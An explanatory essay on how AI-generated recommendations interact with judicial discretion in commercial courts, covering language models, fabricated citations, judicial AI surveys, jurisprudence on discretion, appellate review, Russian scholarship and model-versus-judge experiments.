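# Judicial discretion and AI-generated legal reasoning in commercial courts

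## Commercial courts and the AI output a judge may receive

Judicial discretion is a judge's lawful power to choose between outcomes when the law does not dictate one. In the past few years, judges have gained access to AI systems that can read a case file, analyse the legal issues and write a proposed answer, sometimes as a finished ruling. Commercial courts, which may be separate courts or divisions of other courts, hear business disputes in contract, finance, insurance, company and insolvency cases. When a commercial judge consults an AI system on a point that the law leaves to the judge, this raises the old legal questions of who made the decision and whether the losing party had a chance to answer whatever persuaded the judge. There is little research on commercial courts themselves, and much of the evidence comes from general courts, mostly American, and from tests of the software.

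### What commercial courts decide

London's Commercial Court opened in 1895 to give business litigants judges who knew commercial law and practice. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Range of Commercial Court disputes*, the court hears cases on banking, insurance, shipping, commodities, fraud, arbitration and commercial agreements generally. Litigants bring about 800 claims a year. Between 65% and 75% of the court's business involves at least one international party, and about 40% involves no domestic party.

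Countries organise commercial cases differently. France has separate commercial courts. England's Commercial Court is part of the High Court and has 13 specialist judges and a Financial List for claims significant to the financial markets. New York runs a Commercial Division within its general trial court. The US federal courts have specialist bankruptcy judges, but they send securities class actions to the same district judges who try criminal cases. The Global Legal Post reports that Germany has recently added Commercial Courts and Commercial Chambers, which offer expert judges and proceedings in English. *Commercial Courts* (Mitsi, 2022), written for the Asian Development Bank, compares models from these four countries and others, including Kazakhstan and South Africa.

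The sums in commercial cases are often large. One October 2026 ruling in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judgment summaries for the Commercial Court* (2026) concerned two bonds on a power project in Mozambique, the larger for $86 million. The parties usually have lawyers, so the judge hears argument from both sides, and each side can afford to check what the other files. The contracts are negotiated and may be unique. A finance case in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *2025 judgment summaries* (2025) turned on who could appoint a new trustee for a group of noteholders. The court read the contracts together, in their commercial context, and held that the attempted appointment had no effect. Such an answer depends on how the clauses of one deal fit together, and no other case will have quite the same clauses.

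Businesses also want to know in advance how a court will treat their contract, because they price the deal on that expectation. They can choose another forum if they dislike the likely outcome. The Global Legal Post advises company lawyers drafting a contract to weigh the predictability and right of appeal in the new German courts against arbitration's more flexible evidence rules.

The number of cases matters less in commercial courts than in many other courts. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the average judge in Brazil closes over 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day, and that the courts there have built their own AI tools under that pressure. London's figures work out at about 60 new claims a year for each specialist judge. AI appeals to commercial judges more because each file is long and difficult than because they have many cases.

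### The supply case

An invented dispute, the supply case, illustrates these features. A supplier diverted a manufacturer's deliveries to another customer that paid better, and the manufacturer claims €4 million. Their contract caps the supplier's liability at €500,000, except for "wilful default". The manufacturer also filed its expert report two weeks late. The judge gives the file to an AI system, which recommends applying the cap and excluding the report.

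If the judge agrees about the cap, the manufacturer loses at least €3.5 million of its claim because of how two words are read. The late report resembles those in a real 2025 Commercial Court case, Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank. One judge ruled that expert reports served without permission were inadmissible, and the judge at the later hearing disregarded them.

### How a language model produces legal analysis

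Such a recommendation comes from a language model, an AI system that writes text in answer to a prompt. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents by having it predict the next word or part of a word in a passage, then adjusting its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. The finished model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible continuation and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Ferrari and colleagues point out that the same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Two runs on the supply case could in principle reach opposite conclusions about the cap.

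A basic model of this kind has no separate store of facts to consult. Choe-Groves and Johns (2025), a US trade-court judge and her law clerk, stress this point in *Promises and Perils*, their introduction for other judges. Legal products therefore add a search step. When the judge asks a question, a program called a retriever searches a database of statutes and judgments for the passages that match best. The system places those passages in the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them, with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

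Some retrievers match words and others match meaning, and they make different errors. A search for the words "wilful default" will miss a judgment that uses "deliberate breach" instead. A search by meaning may find that judgment, but it may also return a case on the duties of trustees, where "wilful default" has a separate history.

### Why citations go wrong

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or quotation that does not exist. People in the field usually call it a hallucination, a word that also covers other confident falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of where these come from. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns it well. Birthdays follow none, and a model that has not learned a particular date has nothing to work it out from. Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task,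 sorting true statements from false ones in an even mix, and arrives at this bound:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid?"). The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text, and it tends to be small after the first stage of training. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the fraction is close to zero, and a model that cannot sort the dates is bound to write false ones. A rule of thumb from a related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

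The name of a case doesn't predict the volume and page where a publisher printed it, just as a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. A minor ruling on a supply contract may also appear in a language model's training text only once or never.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with one chance in ten of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guessing. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models with search. Search should help a good deal when it finds the right document, but these tests still reward guessing when it finds nothing.

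In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

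Those figures are a minimum, since they count only cases that do not exist and references that belong to a different case. Liu and colleagues drew up a list of five types of error from real court filings: these two, plus wrong page numbers, altered quotations and real cases that do not support the point. The last is the hardest to notice. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) observes that attributing a legal standard to the wrong case can change a legal analysis while the text still reads plausibly. If the recommendation in the supply case cited a real appeal ruling on "gross negligence" as if it had defined "wilful default", a clerk who checked only that the ruling exists would miss the error.

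Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues built an automated checker on GPT-5 that caught 84.4% of the errors they planted in excerpts from legal briefs. But its combined accuracy score of 55% implies that around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and it caught only about half of the wrong page references.

Legal research tools that retrieve sources may make fewer errors than a model working alone, but they still make them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate for legal research tools at 17% to 33%. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of retriever and model on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence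 did not support ranged from 8% to 48%. This measure is strict. For one GPT-5 system, the figure on the data protection questions fell from 36% to 5% when they counted only claims that the evidence contradicted. None of the four models tested is current, and a data protection code is quite different from a negotiated supply contract.

The study also used a separate set of questions written by hand, and the systems did badly when a question contained a false assumption. A judge who asks which rule bars a late expert report has assumed that some rule does, and the model may answer as if that were true.

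False citations have already reached business litigation. The Al Haroun claim was for £89.4 million (Dourou, 2025, *Qatar National Bank Beats £89M Claim Over Share Deal*). In *Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor*, the trial-level judge, Foxton (2025), records that a colleague had noticed several false citations in statements from the claimant and his solicitor. Some of the cases did not exist, and others did not support the point. The claimant, who is not a lawyer, had got them from AI, and his solicitor had repeated them, so legal representation does not always stop false citations from reaching a judge.

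In the United States, AI-related errors have also come from judges' chambers. In June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey issued a ruling in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, then withdrew it the next month after the defence pointed out mistakes. By then, lawyers in another securities case had cited it as authority. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025), the judge in the case, explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research against chambers policy, and that staff had filed an early draft before the usual checks. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* says the alleged errors included a statement attributed to the company's chief executive that nobody had accused him of making.

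The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025, and the software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

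### Five kinds of output

What a judge receives from these systems varies a great deal in how much of the decision it already contains. In rising order of influence:

1. A summary condenses the pleadings, the evidence or the contract. In the supply case it would give the two sums, the exception to the cap and the date of the late report.
2. A list of authorities names the statutes and earlier judgments that bear on an issue, such as rulings on the meaning of "wilful default".
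3. A predicted outcome states the likely result, perhaps as a 70% chance that the cap applies. It need not give reasons.
4. A reasoned recommendation, or simply a recommendation, proposes how the judge should decide an issue and gives legal reasons. "Apply the cap, because a commercial motive for diverting goods does not amount to wilful default" is one.
5. A draft judgment is text in the form of a ruling, which the judge may edit and adopt.

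Ferrari and colleagues similarly grade some court uses of AI by risk. They rate software that suggests applicable laws and binding precedents as a moderate risk. The risk is high, in their view, when software finds similar cases so that a judge can use the rulings as models. Chinese courts, including Shenzhen's, already use tools for finding similar cases and drafting judgments.

Predicted outcomes often come from an older kind of AI, which finds statistical patterns in past cases. Ferrari and colleagues note that it performs poorly in situations unlike those in its data. This is a problem in a commercial court, where the disputed clause may be unique.

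The list's order is only a rough guide to what will happen in a given case. A summary that omitted the words "except for wilful default" would do more damage than a prediction the judge did not trust. The CorMedix trouble began with research, the second item on the list.

### What judges report using

The best figures on actual use come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges led from Northwestern University. In December 2025, the researchers sent questions to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

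| Task | Judges who reported it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Most of the reported use is therefore for summaries and research. The figures at the bottom of the table are very small. The 1.8% who reported using AI to "make decisions" are two judges, and it is hard to know what they meant. In separate interviews for *Judicial use of generative AI*, a National Center for State Courts project, all 13 judges interviewed, who had taken up AI early, said that judges must remain "the deciders".

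Even the headline figure is uncertain. When the survey asked about tasks, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool on the list. Fifteen judges reported using a tool but also said they didn't use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine points either way, which accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. The response rate was 22.3%, so the share of users among the 502 judges could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those who didn't reply had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

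Of the judges surveyed, bankruptcy judges do the work closest to that of commercial courts. They had the highest response rate, 33.7%, and 32.2% of those who replied (ten of 31) used AI weekly or daily, compared with 13.9% of district judges. With so few bankruptcy judges, this is at most weak evidence about commercial courts.

Judges also reported more use of AI for research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and some did not know what their staff did with AI. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

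## Judicial discretion and its limits

The judge in the supply case has received advice to apply the cap on liability and to exclude the late expert report. Only the ruling on the report is discretionary, meaning that the law would let the judge go either way, though both recommendations look like answers to legal questions. An appeal court will examine the discretionary ruling much less closely than the ruling on the cap, so a bad recommendation about the report is more likely to go uncorrected.

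### What counts as discretion

Commercial judges do at least four kinds of work, and only one of them is discretionary in the strict sense. People often use the term more loosely, saying that a judge "has discretion" whenever a case is hard.

Finding facts means deciding from the evidence what happened. For example, a judge may have to decide whether a supplier's managers knowingly sent one customer's goods to another or a warehouse mixed up the two orders. The evidence may leave the judge unsure, but only one course of events took place, and the judge may not find that something else happened in order to reach a fairer result.

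When interpreting a contract, English judges ask what a reasonable person who knew the background would have understood the parties to mean. Two good judges may disagree about what "wilful default" means, but each must give the meaning they think is right.

A judge who applies a standard decides whether the facts fit a word such as "reasonable". If a contract obliges a supplier to make reasonable efforts to deliver on time, the judge has to decide whether the supplier's efforts were reasonable. This is close to discretion, since people differ about what is reasonable, but a judge who concludes that the efforts fell short must find a breach.

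The judge could exclude the late report, admit it, or admit it on condition that the manufacturer pays for the supplier's expert to answer it. All three could be lawful on the same facts.

### Hart and Dworkin on unclear cases

Legal philosophers disagree about whether judges also have a choice when the law itself is unclear. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought they do. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Every general word has a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, which Hart called its "open texture". In the fringe, he thought, the existing law gives no complete answer and the judge has to supply one. The term "wilful default" surely covers a supplier that destroys the goods out of spite, but one that diverts them for a better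 price, with no wish to hurt the buyer, is arguably in the fringe.

In a 1956 text that Shaw analyses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. A judge who exercises it well reasons within constraints, and Hart thought this fully consistent with the rule of law. Dajović explains in *Hart's judicial discretion revisited* that Hart divided discretion into two main types, express and tacit. It is express when the law openly gives someone the choice, as procedural rules do with late evidence. It is tacit when a judge settles the meaning of unclear words while appearing only to apply them. On this account, the judge in the supply case may have discretion over both questions.

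In *The Model of Rules*, the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion". An official has discretion in one weak sense if applying a standard takes judgment, and in another weak sense if nobody can overrule the decision. The official has discretion in the strong sense if no standard set by the authority in question binds them. In Dworkin's example, a sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol must use judgment but is still bound by a standard, whereas a sergeant ordered to take any five has strong discretion. Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses but denied that they have it in the strong sense.

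He argued that judges who run out of rules turn to principles, and that these principles are also part of the law. One of his examples was *Henningsen v Bloomfield Motors*, a 1960 New Jersey case about a clause much like the supplier's cap. A car maker's contract limited its liability to replacing defective parts, and no rule stopped it from doing so. The court weighed the principle of freedom of contract against others, including the principle that courts should not help one party take unjust advantage of another, and refused to enforce the limit. Lawyers would say that a judge who ignored such principles had made a mistake. That criticism would make no sense if judges were free to ignore them.

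In later work, especially "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin argued that even a hard case has a right answer, the one that follows from the best justification of the statutes and precedents taken as a whole. He imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could work out that answer. Real judges try to do the same within their limits.

An obvious objection is that competent judges still disagree about hard cases and nobody can show which of them is right. Dworkin replied that disagreement does not prove there is no right answer. Hart, in a postscript published after his death, accepted that principles can be part of the law but maintained that they do not settle every case either. In *Dworkin and legal positivism*, Nino objects that Dworkin's attack does not affect the basic claim of Hart's school, which is only that one can and should distinguish the law as it is from the law as it ought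 to be. A person can accept that claim whatever they think about discretion.

The dispute between Dworkin and Hart affects what an AI recommendation could be. If Dworkin is right, advice about "wilful default" is correct or incorrect, and an AI system might in principle find the right answer before the judge does. If Hart is right, some advice proposes a way to complete the law rather than describing it, and checking every citation will not settle whether the judge should accept the proposal. The decision then depends on who has the authority to choose, and the law gives that authority to the judge.

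### Where a commercial judge has a choice

Most of a commercial judge's express discretion concerns procedure and remedies. The examples below come mainly from English law, and other countries set some of the limits differently.

| Decision | What the judge weighs | Where the choice ends |
|---|---|---|
| Late evidence | How serious the delay is, the reason for it, whether the other side can still respond | A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence at all |
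| Costs | Who won, how each side behaved, offers to settle | The loser normally pays, so a judge needs a reason to order otherwise |
| Interim injunction (a temporary order until trial) | Whether money would make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more from a wrong order | The claimant must normally show a serious issue to be tried |
| Stay (a halt to the case) | Whether another country's courts are clearly better placed to try it | If the parties agreed to arbitrate, the judge must stay the claim unless that agreement is defective |
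| Specific performance (an order to carry out the contract) | Whether damages would be enough, whether the court would have to keep supervising | Damages for a proven breach are a right, and the judge cannot withhold them |

The supply case might have involved several of these. When the manufacturer first learned of the diversion, it could have asked for an interim injunction to keep the goods coming. A judge would have weighed the damage to the manufacturer's factory against the damage to the supplier, probably within days and on incomplete evidence. A judge under that pressure would be especially tempted by advice that arrives in minutes.

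The last column shows one kind of limit. Legislation can remove a choice altogether, and precedent can fix which factors count and how much weight they carry. Within those limits, the judge must consider all the relevant factors and only those. For example, a judge may not exclude the manufacturer's report because the manufacturer's lawyers were rude at an earlier hearing, although their conduct could affect the award of costs.

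The parties also limit the judge through the issues they choose to raise. Suppose an AI system generates the argument that the supplier lost the protection of the cap by failing to give a notice the contract required. If the manufacturer never argued this, an English or American judge would not normally decide the case on it, and certainly not without hearing both sides. French and German judges have more freedom to find the applicable law for themselves, but they too must let the parties comment on a new legal ground.

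### How appeal courts review a discretionary ruling

The classic statement of the test in Australia comes from an appeal against a bankruptcy court's ruling, although that ruling was a criminal sentence. Everard House, a bankrupt hardware agent, had bought bath-heaters on credit and pawned two of them without paying the seller. The bankruptcy judge gave him three months' imprisonment, and he appealed on the ground that this was too severe. In *House v The King*, the High Court of Australia (1936) dismissed the appeal. Three of the judges explained that it was not enough for an appeal court to think it would have decided differently. The court has to find an error of one of these kinds:

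1. The judge acted on a wrong principle.
2. The judge let irrelevant matters affect the decision.
3. The judge mistook the facts.
4. The judge left out some material consideration.
5. The result is so unreasonable or plainly unjust that the judge must have gone wrong somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

If the appeal court finds an error, it may make the choice itself, provided it has the material to do so. The fourth judge, Starke, agreed with the outcome and described the limits more generally. He said a sentencing judge's discretion is very wide but must follow reason and justice, not whim or personal opinion.

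In 1912, the High Court of Australia considered a court official's refusal to allow a wife the cost of a second barrister in her separation suit. The official had refused because she could have brought the case more cheaply in a lower court. The state's Supreme Court thought this reason mistaken but declined to interfere. The High Court held that the official had acted on a wrong principle and that the Supreme Court had failed to exercise its own discretion. A court can therefore go wrong by not making a choice at all, and the same complaint could be made against a judge who adopts a recommendation without thinking about it.

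American appeal courts ask whether the trial judge "abused" his or her discretion, which does not require misconduct. The US Supreme Court explained in *Cooter & Gell v Hartmarx* (1990), a case about penalties for a baseless business lawsuit, that a judge necessarily abuses discretion by relying on a wrong view of the law or a clearly wrong assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, the appeal court asks whether the decision falls within the range of acceptable ones. The American and Australian tests are similar in practice, and both allow two judges to reach opposite results on the same facts without either being reversed.

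The boundary between discretionary and other rulings is not always clear. *Standard of Appellate Review for the Exclusion of Evidence Under Section 135*, from an Australian student law society, identifies two competing appellate standards for rulings on whether evidence is admissible, one of which is the test from *House*. In *GLJ* (2023), a case about historical abuse, the High Court of Australia held that an appeal court must decide for itself whether the trial judge was right to halt a claim permanently as an abuse of process, because that question has only one right answer. Lawyers had often called these decisions discretionary.

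Appeal courts differ in how much they defer to a trial judge's interpretation of a contract. English appeal courts decide the question afresh. American ones do the same when the words are clear, but if the words are ambiguous and the trial court heard evidence about what the parties meant, they treat part of the question as one of fact. Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Sattva v Creston Moly* (2014), treating the interpretation of a negotiated contract as generally a mixed question of law and fact that deserves deference.

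### The cap and the late report on appeal

Suppose the judge follows the AI system on both points and the manufacturer appeals in England. On the cap, the appeal judges will interpret the contract themselves, whether the trial judge's view came from an AI system, a textbook or experience. If they think a supplier who knowingly diverts goods for profit is in wilful default, they will replace the ruling, and the AI system's recommendation will no longer affect the outcome. But the manufacturer has to pay for the appeal, and many losing parties settle or give up instead.

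To appeal the ruling on the late report, the manufacturer has to find an error, and the AI system's recommendation may well have caused one. The system might state a wrong principle, such as that courts always exclude late reports. It might misread the file and call the report two months late when it was two weeks late. Or it might leave out that the trial is still four months away, which gives the supplier's expert plenty of time to reply. Any of these errors could justify an appeal if it appeared in the judge's reasons.

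An AI recommendation on whether to admit a late report may set out the right factors and get the dates right, yet favour exclusion when the judge, deciding alone, would have admitted the report on conditions. If the judge follows the recommendation and gives sound reasons about the importance of deadlines, the appeal court has nothing to correct, since either decision was open to the judge. AI advice can therefore have its most lasting effect on decisions where the judge has the most discretion.

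This matters because discretionary rulings often have large consequences. If the late report is the manufacturer's only proof of losses above €500,000, excluding it costs the manufacturer up to €3.5 million, as much as losing on the cap. The manufacturer would then gain nothing by winning the "wilful default" argument on appeal. In *General Electric v Joiner* (1997), a product liability case, excluding the expert evidence effectively ended the claim. The US Supreme Court still refused to make appeal courts review such rulings more strictly merely because they decide the case.

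A safer use of the same software would be to list the relevant considerations without proposing a result. Under the *House* test, leaving out a material consideration is an error, and a tired judge with a long file can easily make it. The list would help the judge avoid that error, with less risk of steering the judge towards a particular result. It could still mislead by omission or emphasis, so the judge would need to compare it with the parties' arguments.

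### Russian scholarship on the arbitrazh courts

Russia has an unusually direct literature on AI and judicial discretion in commercial courts. Its arbitrazh courts are state courts for business disputes, not private arbitration tribunals, and they are far busier than London's Commercial Court. The Supreme Court of Russia's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), the chief justice's annual report, counts over 1.8 million economic disputes decided at first instance in 2025, more than a quarter of them involving bankruptcy. Many of these cases must be alike, and proposals for automated decisions target such cases.

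Several Russian authors define discretion more narrowly than English lawyers do. Belyakova writes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (2024) that a judge exercises discretion only where there is no direct legal regulation, uniform court practice or guidance from a higher court. She distinguishes it, not always consistently, from "inner conviction", the judge's personal assessment of the evidence and of the parties' behaviour. Discretion in this sense is mostly a power to fill gaps, close to Hart's view of discretion where rules are unclear. A ruling on a late report might not count as discretion if the courts already had a settled practice.

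On this definition, discretion shrinks whenever the Supreme Court gives guidance. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026) describes a review of court practice as the Court's main way of giving lower courts binding instructions on interpreting statutes. The chief justice's report states that justice must rest on statute and on the Supreme Court's practice, and criticizes the contradictory rulings that similar cases still receive.

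The most developed proposal is in Danil Drozd's 2024 doctoral thesis on AI in commercial and civil litigation, which Tumanov (2024) summarises and then attacks in *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* Drozd argues that discretion must rest on legal principles, which are too abstract for present or foreseeable AI to apply. He would therefore let AI decide a case alone only if the facts are typical enough to require no discretion and the courts have a clear and consistent practice on the legal point. He also thinks AI could help judges determine whether the law really has a gap.

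Tumanov's best objection is that a case may look routine until someone has analysed it, so an AI system assigned to routine cases would have to recognise the ones that are not. The supply case, for example, looks like a standard claim for undelivered goods under a contract with a cap, and a system that missed the words "except for wilful default" would have no reason to pass it to a human. Tumanov adds that finding a gap in the law is itself a difficult legal judgment, because legislators sometimes leave a matter unregulated on purpose. He would still let AI issue court orders on documented debts, because the debtor can easily have them cancelled.

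Rodikova (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Judicial Discretion*, is more sceptical still. She lists questions that she thinks AI cannot assess objectively, including how far the people who controlled a bankrupt company influenced its position. She also asks which of two Supreme Court rulings on business reputation an AI system would treat as correct. In late 2021 the court ruled that a company suing for defamation did not have to prove it had an established reputation if it claimed no compensation for reputational loss. A year later it ruled that a claimant did have to prove one.

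Parts of her article are out of date, such as the argument that AI cannot assess documents because it fails the puzzles websites use to block robots. A current language model could compare the two rulings and argue for a way to reconcile them, but it would lack the authority to settle the conflict. A trial judge has the authority to choose between the rulings for the case at hand, and the parties can appeal.

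Laptev (2024), in *Integrating Digital Technologies into Russian Legal Arbitrazh Proceedings*, reports a proposal to allow automated "smart decisions" in Russian arbitrazh courts, where the law still allows only humans to judge cases. He sees promise in AI for claims that depend on calculation. He also favours software that detects when a judge departs from legislative rules, and says judges might sometimes have to explain why their decision differs from the machine's. This assumes that the machine has interpreted the rules correctly, but when their wording is unclear, the correct interpretation is what is in dispute.

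### What a recommendation is in law

Drozd also asks what legal role AI would have in a court. He thinks the law needs little change if AI works as a technical assistant, like a clerk, but legislation would have to recognise it as a participant if it takes an active part in deciding. There are more options for a recommendation that a judge obtains privately, which could count as a source of law, evidence, a party's submission or an aid to the judge's own work, each with different consequences.

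An AI system's recommendation is not a source of law. No legislature or court has made it law, and it lacks the consistency expected of a legal rule, since two runs of the same system might produce opposite recommendations. A judge has to follow a source of law, or at least address it, so if the recommendation were one, the manufacturer could appeal because the judge had ignored it. Judges do rely on some material that does not bind them, such as foreign judgments and scholarly articles. They can rely on an AI system's reasoning in the same limited way, if the reasoning is good and they have checked it. Laptev's suggested duty to explain every departure from a recommendation would go further and give the recommendation some legal force of its own.

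Treating the recommendation as evidence would give the parties more protection. They would see it and could challenge it, and the judge could give it no weight. A Russian criminal court treated an AI analysis as evidence in 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Russia* (2026), a survey of AI in that country's justice system. A man accused of battery submitted an AI analysis of a photograph that suggested other causes for the injuries. The court admitted the analysis, found it unsubstantiated and convicted him.

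Evidence proves facts, and courts do not normally take evidence on what their own country's law means. The main exception is foreign law, which English courts treat as a question of fact that the parties usually prove through experts. This matters in London, where many cases are international. An English judge who privately asked an AI system what a German statute means would be collecting evidence that neither side had seen. American federal judges have more freedom, because their rules treat foreign law as a question of law and let them consider any relevant material.

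Parties are responsible for what they submit to a court. In May 2026, the West Siberian District's arbitrazh court fined a company 50,000 roubles for citing court decisions that did not exist or did not contain what the company claimed. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the court rejected AI use as a defence, and that withdrawing the false references later did not help. If the supplier's lawyers had filed the recommendation on the cap, they would have to answer for it and the manufacturer could reply, but neither happens when the judge generates it. The closest comparison is a brief from someone outside the case, which courts receive openly.

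Most judges probably think of AI as an aid, like a textbook or a clerk's memo. A judge may read either without telling the parties, but neither has any authority of its own, and the judge is responsible for the ruling. Russia's Fourth Cassation Court took much the same view in March 2026, when two police officers convicted of bribery argued that AI had written parts of the judgment. The court found no evidence of "robotised justice" and said the law does not forbid technical tools in drafting, provided the court itself makes the decision.

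The comparison is useful but too favorable to the AI system. A textbook is public, so the losing side can find the passage and explain why it is wrong. A clerk owes duties to the court, has no stake in the case, and can tell the judge which cases they actually read. An AI system's recommendation is private, like the clerk's memo, but the system owes no duties, and the recommendation's content depends partly on choices made by a company outside the court. Drozd concedes that any such system will reflect the views of its developers or of the legal writers it learned from. He suggests that groups with conflicting interests design it together, so that no single group controls it.

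A recommendation used only as an aid can still contain material that no aid may supply. Suppose the recommendation on the cap includes claims that a commercial motive does not amount to wilful default, that suppliers in this industry routinely divert goods when prices rise, and that the manufacturer may have given up its right to rely on the exception by accepting part-deliveries. A clerk's memo could properly contain the argument about motive, and the judge may adopt it after checking the authorities. The statement about the industry is a factual claim that nobody has proved, and the point about part-deliveries is a defence that the supplier never raised. The judge should leave both out, or put them to the parties before relying on them.

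## How well AI reasons about commercial law

The judge in the supply case has set aside the unproved claim about the industry and the defence that nobody raised. The remaining argument is that a commercial motive does not amount to wilful default. Its weight depends partly on how well the system that produced it reasons about law, and tests of such reasoning give very different results. One model reached the expected answer in 200 runs out of 200 on a problem that federal judges got right about half the time. Three others failed a written exam for people who decide procurement disputes. The researchers tested models of different ages, set different tasks and used different standards for a correct answer. Hardly any of the tests involved commercial contracts.

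### Two experiments first run on judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models the same case files that other scholars had used in experiments on US federal judges. They began with an experiment in which 31 judges each had an hour to decide a war crimes appeal. The judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction of a man who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether such a person is guilty only if he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The experimenters also varied the defendant's attitude, which had no obvious bearing on the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal.

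Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. It differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man. The precedent did affect GPT-4o and 91 law students who had taken the same test, but sympathy for the defendant had no detectable effect on them.

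Precedent only partly explains GPT-4o's decisions. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76% when the precedent pointed the other way. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could reject one without making a legal error.

Other models were less consistent about sympathy. Posner and Saran ran eight combinations of model and randomness setting on the full case file. Four responded to the defendant's character, one of them in the wrong direction. The inconsistency probably reflects differences between the models. Posner and Saran suggest instead that GPT-4o missed the cues because its input limit forced them to summarise the longest documents, but the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received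 in full.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary civil work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case that the scholars Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges, including bankruptcy judges. The injured passenger's pain and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the file described it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. As in the supply case, the answer determined whether a cap protected the defendant.

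To compare a rule with a standard, the experimenters moved the case between two courts. Wyoming's rule was to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard required the judge to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and apply that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. They also swapped the place of the accident and the shared home state, so that each test led to the cap in some versions and not in others.

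| Court | Test | Accident in Kansas, home in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, home in Kansas | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Rule | Kansas law (cap) | Nebraska law (no cap) | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota | Standard | Nebraska law (no cap) | Kansas law (cap) | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

Overall, 52% of the judges gave the expected answer, compared with 100% for GPT-5. The difference between the judges' results under the rule and under the standard is only borderline statistically significant, because so few of them decided the case under the rule. The two tests also differ in content, not just form, so some judges may have preferred the law of the place of the accident. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

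Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some older models did much worse. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the shared home state every time, so it scored 100% on the standard and zero on the rule. Posner and Saran say that what was true of language models months earlier is no longer true of the newest ones. Their own results will also become outdated, and all the models in this section already have successors.

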